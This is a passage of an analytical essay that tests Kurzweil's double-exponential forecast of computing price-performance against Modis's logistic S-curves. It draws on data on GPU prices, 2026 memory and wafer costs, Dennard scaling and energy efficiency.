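The comparison depends heavily on whether Kurzweil's "calculation" means an ordinary 32-bit operation or the simplest step useful to a neural network. His 2005 assumptions favour the second reading, and Epoch AI's 8-bit figure already includes most of the gain from adopting it. The 32-bit conversion also favours him, because AI chips are much slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than one would expect from their bit-operation counts.

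Using shorter numbers also affects the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs cites a 2019 analysis that found a doubling time of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, 3.0 years for 16-bit ones, and 1.8 years for 16-bit ones that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI considered the last estimate unreliable because it used nine data points, and found no clear difference between 16-bit and 32-bit progress in its own data. After going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, manufacturers can halve the length only twice more, which brings it to one bit. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, the average $1,000 would have bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ at the end of 2025, still 36 times less than the formula predicts.

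Another commenter blamed the shortfall on Nvidia's profits, citing reports that 80 to 90 per cent of the price of its H100 chip was margin. If so, selling at cost would improve price-performance five- to tenfold. But the reported cost may leave out testing and packaging, and it excludes research. In the financial year ending January 2024, Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion. Giving up all of that profit would have cut its prices by a little over half and slightly more than doubled price-performance. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, earned only $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion, so giving up its profit would have barely lowered its prices.

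Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit performance per dollar of purchase price and warns that it ignores lower precision, running costs and better software. All the usual series also rely on manufacturers' published peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

### Prices in late 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, just before memory became much more expensive. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that the system was on course for the fastest start in the company's history. In June, Bernstein analysts had estimated that a rack of 72 Rubin chips would cost about $9.1 million. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports that they put the rack's speed at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations per second.

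In this estimate, each chip costs about $55,000 and its high-speed memory another $15,000. That gives 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁴ for the GB300 in Epoch AI's data. The formula's value for 2026 is therefore about 220 times too high. The speed may be the rate for 4-bit numbers, in which case the comparable 8-bit figure is half as large and the formula's value is about 440 times too high. If the price includes the rest of the rack, either ratio nearly doubles.

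Contract prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 per cent in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The market researcher TrendForce expected another 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter. Together these increases would nearly triple the price in nine months. The firm's forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 per cent. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

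Chip production is also getting more expensive. Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reports that TSMC, the leading contract manufacturer, plans to charge 5 to 10 per cent more for its advanced processes in 2027, and a further 10 to 15 per cent to customers who need extra capacity. By November, chip designers in Taiwan had begun to receive notices of price increases, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

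These increases are small compared with the formula's error. Bernstein put memory and storage at $3.2 million per rack, up from $2.0 million at earlier prices, so the shortage makes the rack about 15 per cent more expensive. At a growth rate of 49 per cent a year, that cancels about four months of progress. Electricity also makes little difference. Even at a high price, its annual cost is about a sixth of the data centre's depreciation. But the formula requires price-performance to more than double every year, and it has no term for a memory shortage.

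### Total capacity and better algorithms

Much of the impression that computing is still accelerating comes from growth in total capacity, which depends on how much people spend as well as on what each dollar buys. Epoch AI's sales data can be used to roughly separate the two. Spending on the chips it tracks rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power, so the amount sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. If spending had stayed level, it would have grown only 2.5-fold.

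Large AI supercomputers show the same pattern. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 of them and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore doubled only about every three years.

Kurzweil's formula is for price-performance, not total capacity. Actual price-performance is far below the formula. In his model, a bigger budget makes price-performance improve faster, so a spending boom should have pushed it above the formula.

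The best argument for switching to capacity is that it has grown faster than the formula requires. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But that growth has not accelerated. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, sustaining even the slower rate would require spending to rise by 68 per cent a year. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, which would reach about $13 trillion a year after five years of such growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow that autumn.

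Better algorithms offer a more interesting defence, because they let people do more with the same hardware. Kurzweil used this argument in his reply to Modis, citing an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Recent AI shows similarly rapid gains. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin can produce text at about a tenth of the cost of its first Blackwell racks (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). This improvement is larger than the one in operations per dollar because it also depends on memory, networking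 and software.

Spending and algorithms have contributed so much that Kurzweil's predictions about what AI can do may come true on time even though his hardware forecast failed. But the cost of a result differs from calculations per second per dollar, which he told Modis was the basic measure. That cost also depends heavily on the task, as the range from 9 to 900 shows, and no one has a series for it that goes back to 1900.

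Adding algorithmic gains to the hardware record would not necessarily restore the upward bend either, unless someone counted only the gains made after 2005. In Grötschel's example, which covers 1988 to 2003, algorithms improved the result far more than processors did. Counting such gains throughout would raise the growth rate both before and after 2005, so the combined curve could bend upward, run straight or bend downward.

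## The logistic curve as the law of growth

In 2006 Modis wrote that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that all natural growth follows the logistic. Kurzweil's formula was hundreds of times too high for the hardware of 2025, but that doesn't make Modis right, because a trend can fall short of a double exponential without following a logistic curve. By the standard he applies to Kurzweil, Modis needs a mechanism that produces logistic growth in computing. To make a forecast, he also needs a way to find the curve's ceiling before growth reaches it.

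### Where the ceiling comes from

Modis gives the example of rabbits in a fenced field of grass. Let X be the number of rabbits. In a nearly empty field, births per rabbit run at b₀ a year and deaths at d₀. As the field fills up there is less grass for each animal, so every additional rabbit lowers the birth rate by b₁ and raises the death rate by d₁. The population then changes at the rate

dX/dt = (b₀ − b₁X) · X − (d₀ + d₁X) · X.

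To simplify this, let α = b₀ − d₀ and M = α / (b₁ + d₁):

dX/dt = α · X · (1 − X/M).

Births and deaths balance when X reaches M, so M is the ceiling. Suppose that b₀ is 1.5, d₀ is 0.5, and each additional rabbit changes both rates by 0.001. Then α is 1 and the field holds 500 rabbits. Integrating the equation gives

ln(X / (M − X)) = α · (t − t₀),

and solving for X gives the usual formula for the S-curve.

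An ecologist can work out this ceiling without extending any curve, by measuring births and deaths at different densities. The law can also account for changed conditions. If the farmer doubles the area of the field, each rabbit crowds the others half as much, b₁ and d₁ halve, and the ceiling rises to 1,000. So the logistic is a good conditional law for rabbits, provided that the field stays the same size and nothing else starts eating the grass. The same reasoning works for a rumour, which spreads when people who have heard it meet people who haven't. Its ceiling is the number of people. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), which models progress in AI as a series of logistic waves, lists many other uses, from bacteria and crop yields to canals and railways.

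*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) says that logistic growth requires a "species" that can multiply and a niche of finite size, and adds that the species should be competing for a limited resource. Computing's price-performance, measured in calculations per second per dollar, is hard to fit into this scheme because it isn't a population, and a cheap calculation on one computer doesn't use up anything that would make calculations cheap on another. The number of computer owners is limited by the number of people, and the number of transistors on a flat chip is limited because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. But price-performance could keep rising after both had levelled off, for instance if manufacturers found a cheaper way to make the same chip.

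Modis does suggest that demand could set a ceiling. He expects people to stop wanting faster computers eventually, as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. That could happen, but he doesn't estimate how much speed would satisfy them. Spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, so buyers do not seem close to that point.

Computing also has a physical limit, but a distant limit hardly affects the logistic equation. In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil put the physical limit trillions of times above the level of computing at the time. If he is right, X/M was less than one part in a trillion and the factor (1 − X/M) was practically 1, so a logistic forecast for the following decades would have been a plain exponential. Accepting the logistic as a law therefore does little to settle the forecast until someone finds M.

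The equation also makes it hard for Modis to explain the record of computing in the twentieth century, which bends upward on a logarithmic chart. Dividing the equation by X gives a percentage growth rate of α · (1 − X/M), which can only fall, so a single logistic never bends upward on such a chart. Modis therefore needs several logistics, either one divided by another or one after another.

### How little an early S-curve reveals

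Far below the ceiling, the S-curve nearly coincides with the exponential M · e^(α(t − t₀)). Because X/(M − X) equals e^(α(t − t₀)), the exponential equals M · p/(1 − p) when the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling. The exponential then exceeds the S-curve by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the S-curve's value.

| S-curve as a share of its ceiling | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
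| 5% | 5% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 67% | 200% |

Modis considers a gap of 15 per cent between an exponential and an S-curve too large to overlook. That may be true for barrels of oil, which companies count carefully, but estimates for early computers differ by up to a factor of three. A threefold gap between the curves appears only when the S-curve has reached two-thirds of its ceiling. A quantity that initially doubles every two years takes only five and a half years to grow from 13 per cent of its ceiling to 50 per cent.

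Modis and his colleague Alain Debecker studied the resulting errors in 1994 by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* gives their rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. In 2007, Modis gave the confidence level as 95 per cent.

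When the data cover less of the curve, the errors are much larger. Modis fitted an S-curve to the world's population since the time of Christ and obtained a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which the population would reach by 2700. He puts the uncertainty at up to 75 per cent in either direction, with 90 per cent confidence. But his fit to the twentieth century alone has a ceiling of about nine billion, and even the bottom of the first range, about 440 billion, is nearly 50 times that. The first range is probably also too narrow, because Modis describes the curve as 23 per cent complete, while the six billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3 per cent of 1.75 trillion.

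All these error estimates assume that the process really is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, examine what happens without that assumption. They replace (1 − X/M) with a general braking term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. One possible term is

the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2X/M.

With this term, growth is exactly exponential until X reaches half the ceiling, and then it begins to slow. If two such processes start at 1 with the same growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million, they are identical until they reach 500. Nobody could tell them apart before then, even with infinitely many perfect measurements. Fitting a logistic to those measurements would still produce a ceiling, but it would come from the choice of formula.

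The choice of curve also matters for real data. Tumour researchers have used the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at 37 per cent of its ceiling, whereas the logistic curve grows fastest at 50 per cent. If a tumour grows fastest at 100 grams, its final weight is 200 grams under the logistic curve and 272 grams under the Gompertz curve.

Forecasters tend to predict a slowdown too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far. Until the real midpoint arrived, each fit put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast, so anyone relying on the fits would have kept predicting that growth was about to slow. Forecasts of oil production have a similar history. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American production would peak around 1970. He also expected world production to peak between 1985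 and 2000, but it kept growing. American production, too, passed its 1970 level in 2018, after hydraulic fracturing made more of the oil worth extracting.

Modis warned about this bias in 2007, when he had been fitting two or three S-curves a day for 22 years. He said that every fitting program tends to set the ceiling too low. To compensate, he usually makes several fits that weight the data points differently, then keeps the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low after ten years. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair. But the correction depends on his judgment, so another forecaster with the same data could get a different ceiling.

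### Dividing performance by price

Modis attributes the upward bend in Kurzweil's charts to dividing one logistic curve, performance, by another, price. Let a and t₁ be the steepness and midpoint of the performance curve, b and t₂ those of the price curve, and P and C constants.

performance = P / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₁)))

price = C / (1 + e^(b(t − t₂)))

The growth rate of price-performance is the rate at which performance rises plus the rate at which price falls:

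growth rate = a / (1 + e^(a(t − t₁))) + b / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₂))).

The performance term starts near a and falls to zero, while the price term starts near zero and rises to b. If prices start to fall long before performance levels off, growth speeds up for a while. But its rate can never exceed a + b, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises without limit.

The table uses a = 0.3, b = 0.2, t₁ = 80 and t₂ = 30. It compares the ratio with a double exponential that starts with the same value and growth rate, and whose growth rate then rises by 0.92 per cent a year.

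| Year | Doubling time of the ratio, in years | Doubling time of the double exponential, in years | Double exponential too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 55 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 80 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 110 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 30 million |

For 55 years the two curves stay within a factor of two of each other as both grow about two billionfold. Data as rough as those on old computers could not distinguish them. Modis is therefore right that a temporary acceleration can be mistaken for a double exponential.

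The acceleration depends on the order of events. If we swap the midpoints, so that performance levels off around year 30 and prices start to fall around year 80, growth almost stops in between, with a doubling time of more than 400 years at year 55. Modis says to estimate the two logistics before dividing, but he gives no estimates, so he doesn't show whether computing accelerated this way.

The record also fits his explanation poorly. Nagy and colleagues found an upward bend in all six of their series, including three that measure performance without dividing by price. In Nordhaus's data, the speed of computing rose about two trillionfold and its cost fell about seven trillionfold relative to other prices. Machines that were cheaper to buy and run therefore account for only a factor of three or four, whereas in the example above the price has to fall 150-fold in 55 years to produce the bend.

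The ratio also has no ceiling. After performance levels off, the price in this formula keeps falling towards zero by the same percentage every year, so price-performance keeps growing exponentially at the rate b. It would have a ceiling only if the formula included a lowest possible price, such as the cost of silicon and electricity, and neither logistic curve includes one.

### How Modis's own forecasts turned out

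A forecaster can do without a mechanism if the method has a good record. One of Modis's successes was his forecast, using data up to 1988, that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States. Some people at the time feared that the disease threatened human survival. Later figures followed his curve closely until about 1995, when better treatment brought deaths down.

His forecasts for computing did much worse. In 2012 Modis noted that Gordon Moore expected only three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the transistor count by eight, and Modis expected somewhat less because growth on an S-curve slows gradually. The newest chip on his chart, Intel's Poulson, has 3.1 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling at about 25 billion. Nine years later Apple released the M1 Max, which has 57 billion on a single piece of silicon. Doubling every two years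 from Poulson would have given about 70 billion by then.

Graphics processors were already bigger in 2012, so they need a separate comparison. Nvidia's largest chip that year had 7.1 billion transistors. By the company's figures, the H100 of 2022 has 80 billion on one die, or 11 times as many. The B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two dies that work as a single processor, which is 29 times the 2012 figure, or 15 times counting only one die. Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 has 336 billion across several dies. Growth has therefore exceeded the forecast of at most eight times, whether one counts a single die or the whole processor.

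Modis had made a similar forecast in 2006, when Moore was expecting five more generations, and allowed for an increase of less than 32-fold. Intel's largest processor in 2005 had about 0.6 billion transistors, so this ceiling was about 19 billion. Six years later Modis raised it to 25 billion, which was still far too low.

Modis also forecast that Internet use would level off.

| | Forecast ceiling | Recent level |
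|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | over 90% |
| European Union | 67% | over 90% of people aged 16 to 74 |
| Rest of the world | 33% | about 70% |

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that six billion people, or about 74 per cent of the world's population, were online in 2025. Outside the United States and the European Union, the share was about 70 per cent. Modis did say that the number of people online would eventually grow by a large factor in Africa, China and India, after roughly a decade of slow growth. But the slow decade did not happen, and more than 60 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union were online by 2022, when his curve should have been levelling off at 33 per cent.

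A likely reason is the cheap smartphone, which let people go online without owning a computer. Modis could answer that his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning events of the kinds that occurred while the data were being collected. A rival's launch of a powerful new product counts as natural because rivals have always launched such products. By that definition, the smartphone hardly excuses the forecast, since new and cheaper devices had been appearing throughout the history of the Internet. If the smartphone counts as unnatural, so might any other important invention, and the method would be of little use for forecasting technology.

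These failures don't support Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because it covers neither transistor counts nor numbers of users. But they are strong evidence against Modis's ability to predict where a ceiling will be, even for quantities that everyone expects to have one.

Modis also estimates the remaining growth without fitting a curve. He looks for the "knee", the point at which a trend begins to seem explosive, and compares it with the ceilings of known S-curves. In 2006 he concluded that growth after the knee never exceeds a factor of 100, and in 2011 he lowered this to between seven and ten. But an exponential looks the same everywhere, and Modis himself shows that the knee moves with the scale of the chart. Someone who placed computing's knee in 1980 would have expected at most a hundredfold improvement from then on, but in Nordhaus's data the cost of a calculation fell more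 than ten millionfold by 2006.

### S-curves within S-curves

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about the overall growth produced by a sequence of technologies that each follow an S-curve. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe Kurzweil's view as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, so that overall growth remains exponential. Modis had replied in his 2012 chapter that the small S-curves fit inside a larger one, an envelope, which also levels off. Kurzweil called the point irrelevant because computing has already gone through several technologies while its price-performance kept growing.

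Modis supports the idea of an envelope with two examples. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both processes had to end, because there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so many railway lines. These examples show that an envelope exists where something limits the total, but whether such a limit applies to computing is still in dispute.

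The S-shape of the individual curves doesn't settle the shape of the whole. Suppose that a technology improves price-performance by a factor F over T years. The average doubling time over that period is

T / log₂ F.

A thousandfold gain in 20 years means a doubling time of two years. If the next technology achieves the same gain in ten years, growth has accelerated. If it brings only a tenfold gain in 20 years, the doubling time rises to six years. Whether the overall curve bends upward, runs straight or levels off depends on how F and T change from one technology to the next. Neither Kurzweil nor Modis has a rule for predicting those changes. Kurzweil offers only the idea that better tools help to make better tools, and Modis only the idea that everything levels off eventually.

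Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, tracked transistors per square millimetre in the densest Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. In each one, density rose about tenfold or more in roughly six years, then hardly changed for at least three. On a score similar to the BIC, where lower is better, the six waves scored −46, compared with −26 for two consecutive exponentials. This supports Modis's earlier claim that slow periods separate successive S-curves. The comparison is slightly biased, though, because Burg and Ausubel identified waves by looking for fast rises followed by flat years.

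The waves show no sign of an envelope levelling off. According to Modis, the steps inside an envelope grow until its midpoint and then shrink. Each of the five later waves had a ceiling eight to 22 times as high as the previous wave's, so each added more density than all the earlier waves together. By Modis's rule, the midpoint can't have come before the last wave, which was centred on 2008.

The study also shows that the ceiling of a single wave can mislead. When Burg and Ausubel fitted the same data with only two large waves, the second had a ceiling of 10 million transistors per square millimetre, with a range of about 9 to 11 million. The H100, a different company's chip, has about 98 million. Someone who trusted the fit in 2013 would have thought the technology was nearly exhausted.

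A broader review supports the same conclusion. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) draws on measurements of more than 30 technologies and concludes that performance improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, with random variation. It tracks the best performance in a whole field, regardless of who achieved it. A single component or company can follow an S-curve, but the flat part usually ends when someone else does better. Researchers once saw such a flattening in optical lithography, which prints circuits on chips, but it did not last. These findings are evidence against Modis's envelope, at least over the decades they cover. They also give Kurzweil little support, because the percentage growth rate is roughly constant rather than rising.

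Modis also has a method for estimating how far along the envelope a technology is without knowing the ceiling. He calculates that S-curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and become shorter towards the end. If product names change three times as often as they used to, he concludes that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. In 2012 he applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone longest without a successor, at a little over five years, and the versions after it had lasted only a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, which by Modis's rule moves the midpoint from the time of XP to about 2018.

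### Milestones and the peak of change

Modis has since applied the envelope to all of human history. He lists turning points such as the printing press and the Internet, assumes that they are equally important, and takes the change each one brought to be inversely proportional to the time until the next. A turning point that came 50 years before the next therefore brought twice as much change as one that came 100 years before the next. He then fits to these values the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic.

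One forecast from this method can be checked. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compared the logistic fit, which predicted the next milestone in 2033, with an exponential fit, which predicted five milestones between 2009 and 2021. He had seen none of the five, and took this as evidence for the logistic. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted the arrival of AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic fit had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential fit. The logistic did better, particularly as the exponential fit had also predicted four more milestones by then. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

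In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) infers from the same curve that change may be at its historical peak. From the Renaissance to AI, the gaps between his milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. A shorter gap means more change, so his measure has never gone down and the data do not contain a peak. The decline is entirely in the future part of the curve, and he estimated it from data on the rising side, where such fits are least reliable. The result also depends on which events count as milestones. Without AI, the last gap would still be open and already longer than 28 years. In any case, the time between great inventions is a poor guide to how many calculations a dollar will buy.

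### Evidence that could decide

Modis expects growth to slow when one technology gives way to another, but Nordhaus's figures do not fit this pattern. The doubling time stayed below two years from 1945 to 1975, while vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits. It lengthened to 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, in the middle of the integrated-circuit era. Modis could say that a smaller S-curve ended within that era, but with S-curves of every size available, he could explain any slowdown as the end of one and any acceleration as the start of another. To make his claim testable, he would have to name the envelope and its ceiling in advance.

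The change from flat chips to three-dimensional ones would be a fairer test if both sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a new technology. Kurzweil's forecast requires three-dimensional chips to bring faster growth than flat chips did at their best. Slower growth, followed by still slower growth from the next technology, would be good evidence for an envelope. However, the test could take a long time, because a single change of technology may take decades.

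A quicker test is to plot the percentage growth rate against the level already reached. For a plain exponential, the growth rate is the same at every level. For a double exponential, it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the level. For a logistic, it falls in a straight line with the level itself and reaches zero at the ceiling, so a measured slowdown can be used to estimate the ceiling. The doubling time of price-performance was 1.1 years around 2000 and about 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. If a single logistic caused the whole slowdown, price-performance had reached 37 per cent of its ceiling by the end of 2025 and can never rise to more than 2.7 times that level. At the recent growth rate of 49 per cent a year, it would pass that ceiling in mid-2028. Between 2006 and 2021, however, the price-performance of graphics processors doubled only every 2.5 years. This is evidence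 against a single logistic, which cannot speed up again after slowing down, although the two measurements are not fully comparable.

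## Learning, research effort and transistor scaling as candidate laws

A limit is of little use to a forecaster if nobody knows where it lies. Engineers and economists have proposed other relations that tie progress to things we can measure separately from the trend: transistor size, the number of units produced, the number of researchers, and the targets that companies share. Any of these relations might serve as a conditional law, but it would support Kurzweil only if it also produced a double exponential rather than an ordinary one.

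### Shrinking a transistor and its voltage together

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor, a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. Their work is the closest thing to a physical derivation of progress in computing. Dennard's rule was to reduce the transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor unchanged, so a small transistor works much like a large one.

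Call the factor κ, the Greek letter kappa. Each transistor then takes up 1/κ² of its former area and switches κ times as fast. Its capacitance C, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 1/κ. The energy for one switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it becomes

C · V² → (1/κ) · (1/κ)² = 1/κ³.

The heat from each square millimetre depends on how many transistors it holds, how often they switch and how much energy each switch takes:

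κ² · κ · 1/κ³ = 1.

A chip full of smaller and faster transistors therefore runs no hotter than the old one. Chip makers usually chose a κ of about 1.4, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows the effects of one such generation if the voltage falls as Dennard prescribed and if it stays the same.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
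|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per area at full speed | × 1 | × 2 |

With falling voltage, each generation multiplies the computation from a given area by 2.8 without extra heat. After n generations the gain is 2.8ⁿ. This is exponential growth if new generations arrive at regular intervals, but Dennard's rules don't specify the interval. A double exponential would require the interval to keep shrinking. To match the acceleration in Kurzweil's formula, a generation that took two years in 2000 would have to take 13 months by 2050.

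Kurzweil assumed in 2001 that a chip with twice the transistors also runs twice as fast, but scaling alone makes it only 1.4 times as fast. Processor clock speeds did double each generation for a while. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that designers gained the extra speed by splitting the work into ever shorter steps and improving the circuits, which raised the heat per area 30-fold. By 2005 they had stopped doing this because they could no longer get rid of the heat.

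Chip makers followed the voltage rule for only about a decade. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s they kept the supply at five volts while features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. They could do this because they had just switched to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power. After that they lowered the voltage in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometres, and then it almost stopped falling.

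The reason is that a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. The leakage is proportional to

e^(−qVₜ/(mkT)),

where Vₜ is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, and m is a number slightly above 1 that depends on the design. The quantity kT/q is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and it stays the same however small the transistor is. In an example that Horowitz and colleagues work through, a change of 160 millivolts in the threshold changes the leakage 100-fold. Lowering the threshold from 400 to 240 millivolts would thus turn a loss of 0.3 per cent of the chip's power into one of about 30 per cent, roughly the level that designers had already accepted as the best compromise. And once the threshold is stuck, lowering the supply voltage makes the chip slower.

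Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls Dennard scaling necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law. It is not sufficient, since somebody must also pay for each new generation, but calling it necessary is too strong. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising for two decades after the voltage stopped falling. Dennard, Cai and Kumar later revised the scaling rules to project continued shrinking at a constant voltage. But manufacturers could no longer run all those transistors faster each generation without more heat, so they put several slower processors on a chip instead. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes this change and its limits.

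Dennard scaling meets the test for a conditional law fairly well. It has a mechanism and an explicit condition on voltage, and its benefits shrank when that condition stopped holding. Dennard had pointed out in the original paper that some voltages would not scale. A careful reader in 1974 could have known to watch for voltage scaling to fail, but not which year it would happen.

### Energy efficiency before and after 2000

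The slowdown is clear in the number of calculations a computer performs per unit of energy. In 2011, Jonathan Koomey found that this number had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. By 2000, efficiency had improved more than ten-billion-fold.

Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, recalls that the 2011 study did not examine the years after 2000 in detail. Koomey later found in the same data that efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years from 2000 on. It had grown 76-fold per decade before 2000 and 14-fold per decade afterwards. The straight line through the whole record had an R² above 0.98, so the close fit hid a slowdown that had begun several years before the study.

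Dennard's rules explain the direction of the change but not its exact size. Calculations per joule increase by a factor of κ³ each generation if voltage falls, but only by κ if voltage stays fixed. If nothing else had improved, the doubling time would have tripled to 4.8 years. Better designs and small reductions in voltage presumably kept the actual increase smaller.

They also don't explain the early part of the trend, which includes vacuum tubes. This favours Kurzweil, because energy efficiency improved at a steady rate across several technologies, as the law of accelerating returns would predict. However, the rate never rose, and when it fell, no new technology was ready to restore it.

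A defender could reply that efficiency at full speed is the wrong measure because most computers sit idle most of the time, as Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD argued in Electronic Design in 2016. The efficiency of AMD's notebook chips in typical use had doubled every 1.7 years since 2008, because designers had learned to switch off idle parts. For servers, efficiency doubled every 1.7 years at light load and every 2.9 years at full load. Koomey and Naffziger expected these savings to run out because idle power cannot fall below zero.

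More recent figures are no closer to the old rate. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. The efficiency of AI chips has grown somewhat faster, doubling every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

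### What a transistor costs

Dennard's rules contain no prices. Smaller transistors make computing cheaper only if manufacturers can fit more of them on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips, without the wafer becoming more expensive by the same factor:

cost per transistor = cost per wafer / transistors per wafer.

A wafer made on the 28 nm process cost about $3,000 in 2014, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* gives the price for a much newer process. (These names label generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) A Tom's Hardware reader commented that transistor density had meanwhile risen 21-fold, from about 14 million to 300 million per square millimetre. With a sixfold rise in the wafer price, each transistor would be 3.6 times cheaper. The reader assumed the wafer price had risen threefold and got a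 factor of seven.

Both estimates are probably too high, because 300 million is the density of the most tightly packed circuits, and a real chip also contains less dense parts. Nvidia's H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, seven times the older figure, but its wafers cost about five times as much, so its transistors are only 1.4 times cheaper. Live in the Future cites data from the Google engineer Milind Shah that show no fall in the cost per transistor since 28 nm. Even the most favourable estimate is far below the 32-fold fall that a decade of Moore's law would have produced at a constant wafer price.

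Reports conflict on how much more a wafer costs at 2 nm, the newest process, than at 3 nm. Design & Reuse expected an increase of over 50 per cent, which would make 2 nm the first major generation in which the cost per transistor rises. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites an increase of only 10–20 per cent. If TSMC's advertised density gain of about 15 per cent is accurate, the cost per transistor rose by about 30 per cent on the first estimate and hardly changed on the second.

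Factory costs explain part of this. TechSpot also reports an estimate by the consulting firm IBS that a 2 nm factory producing 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion to build and equip, about $8 billion more than a 3 nm factory. Spread over five years of full production, that comes to about $9,300 per wafer, compared with $6,700 for 3 nm.

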